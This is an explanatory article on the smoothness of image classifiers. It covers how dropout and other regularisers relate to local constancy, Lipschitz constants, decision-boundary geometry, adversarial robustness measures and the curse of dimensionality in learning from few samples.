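# Classifier smoothness under dropout and other regularisers, and why learning from few samples only approximates human perception

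## Classifiers, training data and regularisation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". To build one, developers choose a formula with many adjustable values, gather pictures that people have labelled, and run an algorithm that adjusts the values until the formula reproduces most of those labels. The finished classifier returns a label for every possible picture, although its training examples cover very few of them. Its labels for the rest depend partly on the examples and partly on the details of training. Developers often change those details so that the classifier does better on new pictures, which is called regularisation. One of the best-known methods is dropout, which switches off random parts of the classifier during training.

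### Images as points in a space

A digital image is a list of numbers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 30,000 numbers because each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so each picture has 3,072 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, these 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The usual input for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, measures 224 by 224 pixels and so has 150,528 dimensions.

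Distance and direction work in this space much as they do on paper, although nobody can visualise it. A slight change to an image moves its point a short way, and a gradual fade from one image into another traces the straight line between their points. Every other arrangement of coloured dots also has a point in the space, and nearly all of these arrangements look like television static.

Most measurements of classifiers use one of four public datasets. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) used all of them except SVHN (Street View House Numbers) in the paper that introduced dropout, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*.

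| Dataset | Content | Values per image | Classes | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | 10 | 60,000 |
| SVHN | Digits from photographs of house numbers, in colour, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 10 | about 73,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 |
| ImageNet (competition version) | Photographs of objects, usually 224 × 224 pixels after resizing | 150,528 | 1,000 | roughly 1,000 per class |

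The four datasets differ greatly in difficulty. According to Hanada, a classifier that computes just one weighted sum of the pixels per digit gets about 90% of new MNIST digits right, and convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, exceed 99%. A finding based only on MNIST is therefore weak evidence about photographs.

### From scores to a label

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) write a classifier as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}^C$ in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to small adversarial changes to the input. The function takes the $d$ values of an image $x$ and returns $C$ scores, or logits, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the image's predicted label.

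Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the scores in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The layers between the image and the scores are called hidden layers. Without the nonlinear function, the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a network with ReLU computes a continuous function made of linear pieces. Each score is then like a landscape of flat, tilted facets over the space of images.

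A further step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

Suppose an image receives a score of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding the same constant to all three scores does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Doubling the scores raises the probability of dog to 0.98 but leaves the label the same.

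### Training and testing

Training needs a number that expresses how badly the classifier is doing. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. In the example above the loss is 0.14 if the picture shows a dog and 2.14 if it shows a cat. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and with all the adjustable weights gathered in $\theta$, the quantity to minimise is the average

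$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i;\theta).$$

Gradient descent minimises the loss. Hanada compares it to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. At each step the algorithm computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a small distance downhill, $\theta\to\theta-\eta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, stochastic gradient descent uses only a small random batch of training images at each step, which reduces the computation and adds some noise. The procedure finds a low point near where it started, which need not be the lowest one.

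The softmax never returns a probability of exactly 1, so this loss never reaches zero. Even after the classifier labels every training image correctly, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making the scores larger. Doubling the scores in the dog example cuts the loss from 0.14 to 0.02 without changing any label, but it also doubles how much a small change in the image moves the scores, which makes the classifier less smooth.

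Developers minimise the training loss to get a low error on new images, and they estimate this error on a test set kept out of training. Zhao defines the empirical risk as the average loss over the training sample, and the population risk as the expected loss on a fresh draw from the process that produced the sample. The algorithm can compute only the empirical risk. Even the population risk covers only the kind of image that the process tends to produce, so a good test result on photographs does not guarantee a good result on static, or on an image halfway between two photographs.

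### What the labels are

The human labelling of an image is the spread of answers that many people would give if asked what it shows. A training set records this spread for only a small sample of possible images, and usually reduces it to one label per image. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, note that the label in common benchmarks is either the most frequent human answer or the choice of the dataset's creators. Training then treats every other class as having probability zero.

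To record what a single label leaves out, Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 participants on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. The answers split between classes for only a minority of images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used the same judgments to compute a score that rises as people's answers depart from the official label, and found it below 0.1 for more than 80% of the test images. The single label is therefore usually a fair summary on CIFAR-10.

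That result concerns CIFAR-10 photographs, which were chosen to show one dominant object that could plausibly bear the class name. People would probably disagree far more about a blend of a frog and a ship, or a patch of fur filling the frame, but the dataset has no human labels for such images.

Cross-entropy loss is in principle well suited to learning a spread of answers because, as Hanada proves, its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. With unlimited images and labels drawn from individual people's answers, the best possible classifier would therefore reproduce the human labelling wherever those images fall, but real training uses a limited number of images and doesn't draw its labels this way.

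### Overfitting and regularisation

A formula with enough adjustable values can fit its examples perfectly and still be useless elsewhere. Hanada illustrates this with six points scattered around the curve $y=x^2$. A polynomial of degree five has six coefficients, so it can pass through all six points exactly, but it then swings wildly outside the region of the data. In overfitting like this, the training error goes down while the error on new data goes up. Image classifiers can also overfit. If a training set contains a few white dogs and no white cats, a classifier can lower its loss slightly by linking white fur with "dog", and it may then mislabel a white cat.

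Neural networks have more than enough capacity to memorise their training labels. Zhao recounts experiments from 2017 in which Zhang and colleagues gave real images random labels. Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent fitted those labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on test images stayed at chance. A network can therefore fit its training labels without learning anything useful about other images. Networks trained on real labels often do not overfit badly, but the experiments show that the form of the network is not enough on its own to prevent overfitting.

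Regularisation is any change to training that aims at a lower error on new data rather than a closer fit to the training data; *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), a tutorial review, gives much the same definition. The definition is broad, and the methods it covers work in quite different ways:

- Weight decay adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, so that large weights have to earn their place. The link between white fur and dogs helps with only a handful of training images, and the penalty can outweigh so small a gain.
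- Early stopping ends training when the error on a separate validation set begins to rise.
- Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, for instance mirrored or slightly rotated ones, with the original labels. It brings in some extra knowledge of human labelling, namely that a person would call a mirrored cat a cat.

Dropout sets each hidden unit to zero with probability $q$, the dropout rate, at every training step, so that no unit can depend on particular other units being present. All units stay on after training, so current software scales up the surviving units by $1/(1-q)$ during training to keep the average signal the same (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

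Some regularisation is explicit, like the penalty in weight decay, and some is a by-product of the training algorithm. For example, the noise and step size of stochastic gradient descent can favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Dropout falls in between, since its noise acts on average much like a penalty, although it adds no term to the loss.

A regulariser that reduces overfitting does not necessarily make the classifier smoother. An overfitted classifier is sensitive to the choice of training examples, and would give different answers if a few of them changed. Smoothness concerns how sensitive a trained classifier is to changes in its input. A regulariser may reduce both kinds of sensitivity, but a lower test error does not measure smoothness.

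### Adversarial examples and distance

Adversarial examples are the most striking evidence that classifiers are sensitive to their input. An adversarial example is an image that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the classifier's label changes but a person's does not. In the notation of Croce and colleagues, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$, within a permitted set, that gives a wrong class the highest score in $f(x+\delta)$.

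There are two common ways to measure how much an image has changed. The Euclidean distance, or $\ell_2$, is the straight-line length $\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2}$. The maximum distance, or $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_j|\delta_j|$. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in Euclidean distance and 8/255 in maximum distance. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues use a maximum distance of 4/255. Image files usually store 256 levels of brightness per colour, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels.

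The two limits permit different changes. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the image moves a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit of 0.5. Conversely, the Euclidean limit allows an attacker to change a single value by half its full range, which the maximum-distance limit forbids. A claim that a classifier is stable "within a small distance" therefore means little unless it specifies which distance.

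Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still labelled correctly. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find errors that these attacks missed.

Neither distance measures what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can move its point a long way, yet hardly anyone would see the difference. Croce and colleagues adopt limits at which the true label should stay the same, and they call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the customary limit of 8/255 is unrealistically strong for CIFAR-10, since even simple detectors could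 spot nearly all the images altered by the benchmark's standard attack. This objection matters for security, where a defender might filter out such images, but it matters less for studying smoothness, which needs only a fixed distance within which people's labels don't change.

Training constrains the classifier at the training images but leaves most of its behaviour elsewhere undetermined. Data alone cannot determine the rest. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, points out that a model with a finite training set has to rely on assumptions, and that any learning algorithm suits some kinds of data better than others. Regularisers are one way to introduce such assumptions. How do dropout and other regularisers affect a classifier's predictions near the training points and between them? And why do those predictions only approximate a person's, even when they are right on nearly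 every test image?

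## What it means for a classifier to be smooth or locally constant

Researchers use the word "smooth" for several different properties of a classifier. It can mean that the predicted label stays the same around an input, that the scores change slowly as the input changes, that the decision boundary stays mostly away from the data, or that the training loss changes little when the weights change. A classifier can have some of these properties without the others, so findings about dropout's effect on smoothness depend on which property a study measured.

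### Regions of constant label

*Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) defines the decision region of a class as the set of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. The decision boundary is the set of points with differently labelled inputs arbitrarily close to them. On a sheet of paper, the regions would be areas and the boundary would be a line between them. In the space of CIFAR-10 images, the regions have 3,072 dimensions and the boundary has 3,071.

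A classifier is locally constant at an input $x$ with radius $r$ if every input within that distance receives the same label:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x')=\arg\max_c f_c(x)\quad\text{for all }x'\text{ with }\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r.$$

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives this definition for the Euclidean distance, and it works equally well for the maximum distance.

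Nearly every input meets the definition for some radius. The scores of a neural network are continuous, so if one score leads at $x$, a small enough change to the image cannot overturn the lead. The only exceptions are ties, which lie on the decision boundary, and the boundary has no volume, just as a line has no area. Local constancy is therefore a very weak condition unless a radius is stated. Even a classifier whose label flips every thousandth of a brightness level would be locally constant nearly everywhere. Classifiers differ in the largest such radius, which is the distance from the input to the nearest point of the decision boundary.

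A classifier that returns "cat" for every picture has an infinite radius everywhere but is useless. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a separate word, "astute", for a classifier whose label is both constant within the radius and correct. A classifier's robust accuracy for that radius is the share of inputs at which it is astute.

The data also limit how large the radius can be, because a classifier must change its label somewhere between two images that it labels differently. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in maximum (L∞) distance. A classifier could therefore correctly label everything within almost 0.106 of every training image, which is more than three times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. In SVHN, the smallest distance is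 0.094, even excluding three duplicate or very noisy examples. A larger collection of images might contain closer pairs.

### How fast the scores change

The radius depends on how quickly the scores change as the image moves. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If $L$ is 10, moving an image by 0.1 changes its scores by at most 1. The constant is global when the pairs range over the whole input space, and local when they stay within a given distance of one input.

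The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every score with respect to every pixel value, and its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any small change to the image. For a differentiable function, the global Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm anywhere in the input space. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is the same everywhere on each flat facet of the scores, so the global constant is the slope of the steepest facet. One steep facet in a region that contains only static is enough to make the global constant large, so the local constants around photographs are more informative for questions about photographs.

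A classifier's Lipschitz constant also depends on how one measures changes in its input and output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), allows a different distance for each, and the same classifier can have very different constants under different choices of distance.

How smooth a classifier appears also depends on whether a study measures its scores or its probabilities. Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, where earlier work had reported 1, so the probabilities move at most half as far as the scores, and often much less. With two classes, a small increase in the top score's lead raises the top class's probability by a quarter of that increase when the probability is 0.5, but by only a fiftieth when it is 0.98. A very confident classifier can therefore have almost constant probabilities around an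 image even though its scores are changing fast.

### From a score gap to a radius

A short argument links the Lipschitz constant to the radius. Suppose that the top class $y$ leads every other class by at least $g$ at the input $x$, and that no single score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance near $x$. After a move of length $d$ to $x'$, the top score has fallen by at most $Ld$ and any rival score $f_j$ has risen by at most $Ld$. Hence

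$$f_y(x')-f_j(x')\ \ge\ \bigl(f_y(x)-Ld\bigr)-\bigl(f_j(x)+Ld\bigr)\ \ge\ g-2Ld.$$

The right-hand side is positive when $d<g/(2L)$, so the label stays the same within that distance, provided the limit $L$ on the scores applies that far out. Yang and colleagues prove the case where the gap $g$ is 2 and $L$ is $1/r$, which gives a radius of $r$.

With a score gap of 3 and a Lipschitz constant $L$ of 10, the label stays the same within a distance of 0.15. Multiplying all the scores by 10 raises the gap to 30 and $L$ to 100, so the radius is still 0.15. If scores grow during long training, the larger Lipschitz constant can therefore make a classifier look much less smooth even though its decision boundary hasn't moved. Comparing the Lipschitz constants of networks, for instance those trained with and without dropout, is little help in judging how stable their labels are unless the score gaps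 are also taken into account.

The gap between the top two class scores does not by itself determine how far an image can change before its predicted class does. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant, points out that a standard network may have a much larger gap at an image than such a network, but that gap can close within a far smaller distance. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still guarantee its predictions only within tiny radii if its training ignored the gap.

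The label may stay the same much further out than the guaranteed radius $g/(2L)$. For example, if brightening a picture raises every score at the same high rate, the classifier's Lipschitz constant is large, but brightening never changes the label. Some methods guarantee a larger radius by directly bounding how fast the difference between two scores can change. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* describes computing a separate constant for the gap between the top class and each rival, so that a rise shared by both scores need not add to the constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* uses one constant for the whole list of scores, measured by Euclidean distance. The gap between two scores can then shrink at a rate of at most $\sqrt2\,L$, so the radius is $g/(\sqrt2\,L)$. With $L=10$ for this constant, a gap of 3 guarantees a radius of 0.21 instead of 0.15.

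Yang and colleagues use the same argument to show that accuracy and a large radius are compatible. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and that each class's score is minus the distance from $x$ to the nearest image of that class, divided by $r$. Moving $x$ by $d$ changes its distance to any set of images by at most $d$, so each score changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. When $x$ is one of the images, its own class scores 0 and every other class scores $-2$ or less. This gap of at least 2 shrinks by at most $2/r$ per unit of distance, so the label holds within $r$.

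If only the training images are available, this classifier gives every image the label of its nearest training image. It has the largest possible radius around the training data, but the proof doesn't guarantee that its labels are right for new photographs.

### Average and worst-case change

An image with thousands of pixels can change in a great many directions, and most of them have little effect on any given score. Take a single linear score on a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Change every pixel value by 0.031. Each change moves the score up or down by 0.00031. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the movements cancel, and the typical total is

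$$0.00031\times\sqrt{3072}\approx0.017.$$

If each sign matches the sign of its weight, nothing cancels and the total is $0.00031\times3072\approx0.95$. The two altered images are equally far from the original, in both Euclidean and maximum distance, but the second changes the score 55 times as much. If the lead over the next class were 0.5 and the other scores did not change, an attacker could easily change the label, but random noise would almost never do so.

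The factor of 55 is the square root of 3,072, so it grows with image size and would be 388 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. A classifier that is robust to random noise may therefore still have a tiny radius of constant label, especially on larger images. The Lipschitz constant of the same linear score is 0.55 per unit of Euclidean distance and 30.7 per unit of maximum distance, so a Lipschitz constant needs a stated distance.

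One common measure of average change is geometric complexity, which Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define for a network $f$ and a set of images $D$ as

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert_F^2.$$

The term inside the sum is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian at one image. Dividing it by the number of input dimensions gives the average squared rate of change of the scores in a random direction. Geometric complexity therefore averages over directions as well as images. For the linear score, it equals the sum of the squared weights, about 0.31, but the aligned change can't be calculated from this value without also knowing the dimension.

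Dherin and colleagues show that geometric complexity is at most the number of classes or the number of input dimensions, whichever is smaller, times the square of the global Lipschitz constant. A low geometric complexity doesn't limit the Lipschitz constant, because a network's output can change slowly at the training images and very steeply where there are no data. Geometric complexity has the practical advantage that it can be computed exactly for a given network and dataset.

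Yang and colleagues use a measure that lies between the average and the worst case, which they call the empirical Lipschitz constant:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_i')\rVert_1}{\lVert x_i-x_i'\rVert_\infty}.$$

For each test image, the measure uses ten gradient steps to search for the nearby image with the largest ratio of score change, summed over all classes, to maximum distance. It then averages these worst-case ratios over the test images. Because the search can miss the worst direction, the reported figure may be too low.

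An ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained in 2020 had an empirical constant of about 426. Judging by the search, a change of 0.031 could therefore move the ten scores by at most about 13 in total. The network classified 94% of unaltered test images correctly, but none under an attack of that size. An ordinary network for Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes, had a constant of about 32,000. The two constants are not comparable, because a maximum distance of 0.031 or 0.005 lets an attacker alter far more pixels in a larger picture. Even on one dataset, the measure rises when all the scores are scaled up, a weakness it shares with any Lipschitz constant that ignores the gap.

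### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for networks of every size. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore bounded it from below and above. The lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian across the training images. The upper bound is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. This holds because the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weights, that of ReLU is 1, and that of a chain of layers is at most the product of their constants.

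They first tested the bounds on a problem small enough to check. They drew 45 points in the plane from three overlapping classes and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it fitted every point. In two dimensions, the Jacobian can feasibly be computed nearly everywhere, and its largest norm on a grid of a million points was 144.2. The lower bound, computed from the 45 training points alone, was 135.8, and the upper bound was 389.1. The lower bound was close to the grid maximum because the scores changed fastest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points.

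For large networks, the upper bound is too loose to be informative. In ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart, and the upper bound was around $10^{27}$ even before training. The product of the layer constants is accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Overestimating by a factor of 6.3 in each of 50 layers produces an error of 40 orders of magnitude. Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare them using attention, have no such upper bound, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

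Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is the better estimate. To look for steeper places, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms in a smaller network, ResNet18, and blended them in pairs. The norms at the blends were larger, but by less than a factor of two. Adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 also raised the lower bound only slightly. These results are good evidence about the space near and between photographs, but there could be much steeper places elsewhere, since nobody can search 150,528 dimensions as thoroughly as a two-dimensional plane. Computing even the lower bound on all of ImageNet for one network takes almost as much computation as training the network, so for ResNet50 they used 200,000 images instead.

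More elaborate methods narrow the interval but need more computation. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) compares several of them. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) covers two recent variants of LipSDP, which solves a simplified version of the problem by convex optimisation.

| Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm over a sample of images | Lower bound | High for large images and datasets |
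| CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients | Local estimate without a guarantee | Suits large networks |
| Product of the layer constants | Upper bound, extremely loose for deep networks | Low |
| LipSDP | Upper bound, often tight | Grows with depth |
| ECLipsE | Upper bound, nearly as tight as LipSDP in tests | Lower than LipSDP |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Upper bound, usually looser than ECLipsE | Lower still |
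| LipMIP, which solves an integer programme | Exact for ReLU networks on a bounded set of inputs | Very high |

Whether to use an upper or a lower bound on $L$ depends on the purpose. Only an upper bound gives a guaranteed radius, $g/(2L)$, but if the bound is 40 orders of magnitude too large, that radius is too small to be useful. A lower bound may miss the steepest direction and so give too large a radius. It can still show whether one network is steeper than another around the same images, which is what most studies of regularisers need.

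### Where the decision boundary lies

The scores affect the label only by setting where the decision boundary lies, and some researchers measure the boundary directly. If an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2 from an image, the radius at that image is less than 0.2. Attacks therefore give upper limits on the radius, while $g/(2L)$ with a valid $L$ gives a lower limit.

Boundary volume measures how much decision boundary lies in a chosen part of the input space. The boundary's area is impractical to compute in thousands of dimensions, so Burfitt and colleagues measure the volume of a thin layer containing every point within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. When $\varepsilon$ is small and the boundary is smooth, this volume is approximately $2\varepsilon$ times the boundary's area, by a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939.

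To estimate the volume, Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points from the chosen region, attack each one, and count the share for which the attack finds another label within $\varepsilon$. This share estimates how often the radius of constant label is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The sampling error depends on the number of points, not the dimension. With 100,000 points, the probability of an error above 0.01 is about two in a billion. The attack is a larger source of error. They use a fast one that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, and it misses some nearby boundaries, so the estimate tends to be too low.

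The result depends heavily on the region. Burfitt and colleagues define three versions:

- **Bvol** covers every possible image. Most of these are static, and the attack often fails there because the gradients vanish, so the measurements were noisy.
- **TrainBvol** covers small cubes around the training images. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the cubes extended 0.05 from each image in maximum distance, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.0025.
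- **LAdvBvol** covers cubes around points on the boundary itself. To find these points, the procedure follows the straight line between two training images of different classes and halves it repeatedly until it has located the change of label.

Of the three measures, TrainBvol comes closest to measuring local constancy around the data. LAdvBvol measures how much the boundary folds and twists between classes. In several of the experiments, a higher dropout rate lowered one of these two measures and raised the other.

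Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked at how the distance to the boundary varies with direction. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then repeatedly searched for the shortest such change at right angles to all the previous ones, until they had 50 directions. The distances grew slowly from one direction to the next. They should have jumped after the first few if adversarial examples lay in a few narrow spikes of another class's region. Random directions within the space spanned by the 50 also mostly met the boundary at similar distances, although it was occasionally much further away.

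An ordinary network with 95% accuracy on unaltered images had 51% accuracy after a change of Euclidean length 0.1 in the closest of these directions, and 84% after a change of the same length in the tenth closest. At length 0.25, accuracy fell to 2% and 10%, and at 0.5 it was zero in each of the first ten directions. The radius of constant label was therefore below 0.25 for nearly all the images, and changes of length 0.5 in many independent directions were enough to leave the region.

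This is consistent with the calculation with random signs, because fifty directions are a small part of 3,072 and a random change to all the pixels lies almost entirely outside them. Around a typical photograph, the region of constant label is wide in most directions and narrow in a minority of them.

Paiton and colleagues also measured how strongly the boundary curves, using networks with smooth units instead of ReLU. Curvature is another property that "smooth" can refer to, and it is separate from distance, since a flat boundary can pass very close to an image. In their networks, adversarial training (training on images altered to raise the loss) both moved the boundary away from the test images and flattened it.

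### Flatness in the weights

A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights, with the images held fixed, hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Many researchers have linked flat minima to low error on new data, but a flat minimum does not necessarily make the scores smooth in the input.

The main difficulty is that the same classifier can be flat or sharp depending on how its weights are scaled. A ReLU unit with an incoming weight $w$ and an outgoing weight $v$ contributes $v\max(0,wx)$ to a score. Multiplying $w$ by 10 and dividing $v$ by 10 does not change this contribution for any input, but a change of 0.1 in $v$ then has ten times the effect on the score, so the loss is steeper in that direction. Miyagawa (2026) notes in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* that simple measures of flatness depend on such rescaling although the function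 does not. Every measure based on the scores or the labels stays the same under this rescaling.

A minimum can become flatter while the classifier becomes less smooth in its input. Once a network labels all its training images correctly, scaling up its scores makes the minimum flatter, because the loss levels off near zero, but also raises the Lipschitz constant. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) proves for networks with a single input that solutions with infinitely large scores are arbitrarily flat even when they have memorised wrong labels. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not reach such solutions, particularly with many training examples. The proof is therefore more useful as evidence against a general link between flatness and smoothness than as a description of ordinary training.

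There is nevertheless a real connection, which runs through the first layer. That layer multiplies the image $x$ by a table of weights $W$. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the product by $W\delta$, and a suitable change to the weights has exactly the same effect:

$$W(x+\delta)=(W+\Delta W)\,x,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

A network that tolerates every small change to its first-layer weights must also tolerate some changes to its training images. Earlier work used this connection to derive limits on how fast the network's output changes with its input. Miyagawa reformulates that work with a measure of flatness that rescaling does not affect.

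A guaranteed radius derived from flatness can be wrong. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published certificate that infers robustness to input changes from the curvature of the loss in the weights, and constructs a counterexample in which the certificate fails by a factor of more than 210. The certificate omits the slopes of the loss for individual images. These slopes average to zero at a minimum, but individual ones can still be large.

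## Why few samples leave a high-dimensional classifier undetermined

Training on CIFAR-10 uses 50,000 labelled images, and the finished classifier must return a label for every other point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The argument that many of these labels will differ from a person's runs as follows:

1. The training labels constrain the classifier's output only at the training images.
2. Everywhere else, the label depends on built-in preferences: whatever in the network's form, its starting weights and its training procedure favours one function over another when both fit the examples.
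3. These preferences differ from those behind human judgements.
4. The classifier's labels therefore diverge from people's where training images are sparse.

The loss depends only on the classifier's scores at the training images, so two functions that agree on those images have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. With ten classes, 20 further images can be labelled in $10^{20}$ ways, all compatible with a perfect fit to the training set. Ordinary networks can fit random labels, so their architecture alone rules out few of these labellings, and the choice among them must depend on something other than the training labels.

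Geometry cannot establish that a classifier trained on few samples only approximates human judgement. If a network generalised from the samples as a person does, sparse data would do no harm. Evidence that they generalise differently has to come from experiments, such as those showing that classifiers rely on predictive patterns people do not use. Even if they generalise differently, they can give the same label to a given image, so the argument implies that they disagree somewhere in the unsampled space, but it cannot be used to predict where.

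### Counting the empty space

The training images are sparse in the input space. Splitting the range of each of the 3,072 values into a dark half and a bright half divides the space into $2^{3072}$ cells, or about $10^{925}$. The training images occupy at most 50,000 of them, which is less than one in $10^{919}$. Collecting a billion times as many images would change the exponent by only nine. The cells are also coarse, since two images in the same cell can differ by almost half the brightness range in every value. Even in a space of 16 dimensions, the same split would produce 65,536 cells, more than there are training images.

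The count alone doesn't show that learning must fail. Suppose the correct label depended only on whether a picture's average brightness exceeded some threshold. A learner restricted to rules of that kind could estimate the threshold from a few dozen images and then label nearly every cell correctly, including cells without an example. Empty cells are a problem for a learner that needs examples in each cell, so success depends on how a learner extends labels from occupied cells to empty ones.

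### Assuming that nearby images share a label

The most common answer is to assume local constancy: if $x$ is close to $x'$, then $f(x)$ should be close to $f(x')$. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (2005), Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux examined how far this assumption can take a learner that has no other. They studied kernel machines, which compute

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/h^2}.$$

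Each training example $x_i$ adds a bump of width $h$ and adjustable height $\alpha_i$ to the score. Far from all the examples, the bumps shrink towards zero and the score approaches the constant $b$.

The width $h$ is a compromise, because wide bumps blur real differences between neighbouring regions and narrow ones leave few examples to average over. For a broad class of such estimators, the expected error has the form $C_1/(nh^d)+C_2h^4$. With the best choice of $h$, it falls only as $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. If $n_1$ examples give a certain error in one dimension, the same error in $d$ dimensions takes on the order of $n_1^{(4+d)/5}$. Because of this growth, known as the curse of dimensionality, a problem that needs 100 examples in one dimension would need about four billion in 20 dimensions and $10^{1230}$ in 3,072.

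Bengio and colleagues also proved that if some straight line has to cross the decision boundary $2k$ times, a Gaussian kernel machine needs at least $k$ training examples with non-zero heights. Each bump in the score is a one-dimensional Gaussian along that line, and by an earlier theorem a sum of $k$ such Gaussians crosses zero at most $2k$ times. A pattern of stripes with 1,000 changes of label therefore needs at least 500 examples, although one short sentence could describe it completely.

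Their most extreme case is parity, where the input is a string of $d$ bits and the label depends on whether the number of ones is even. Changing any bit changes the label, so every input's nearest neighbours have the opposite label. A kernel machine needs at least $2^{d-1}$ bumps, or 524,288 for 20 bits, if the bumps have equal width and are centred on possible inputs. If the centres can lie anywhere, $d+1$ bumps are enough. Most of the bumps are therefore needed only because each must be centred on an individual example.

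Some methods spread labels through a network of neighbouring images, most of them unlabelled. They cannot produce more regions of constant label than there are labelled examples, because setting all the scores to zero in a region without a labelled example would lower the loss that the method minimises. A class made up of several separate regions therefore needs a labelled example in each.

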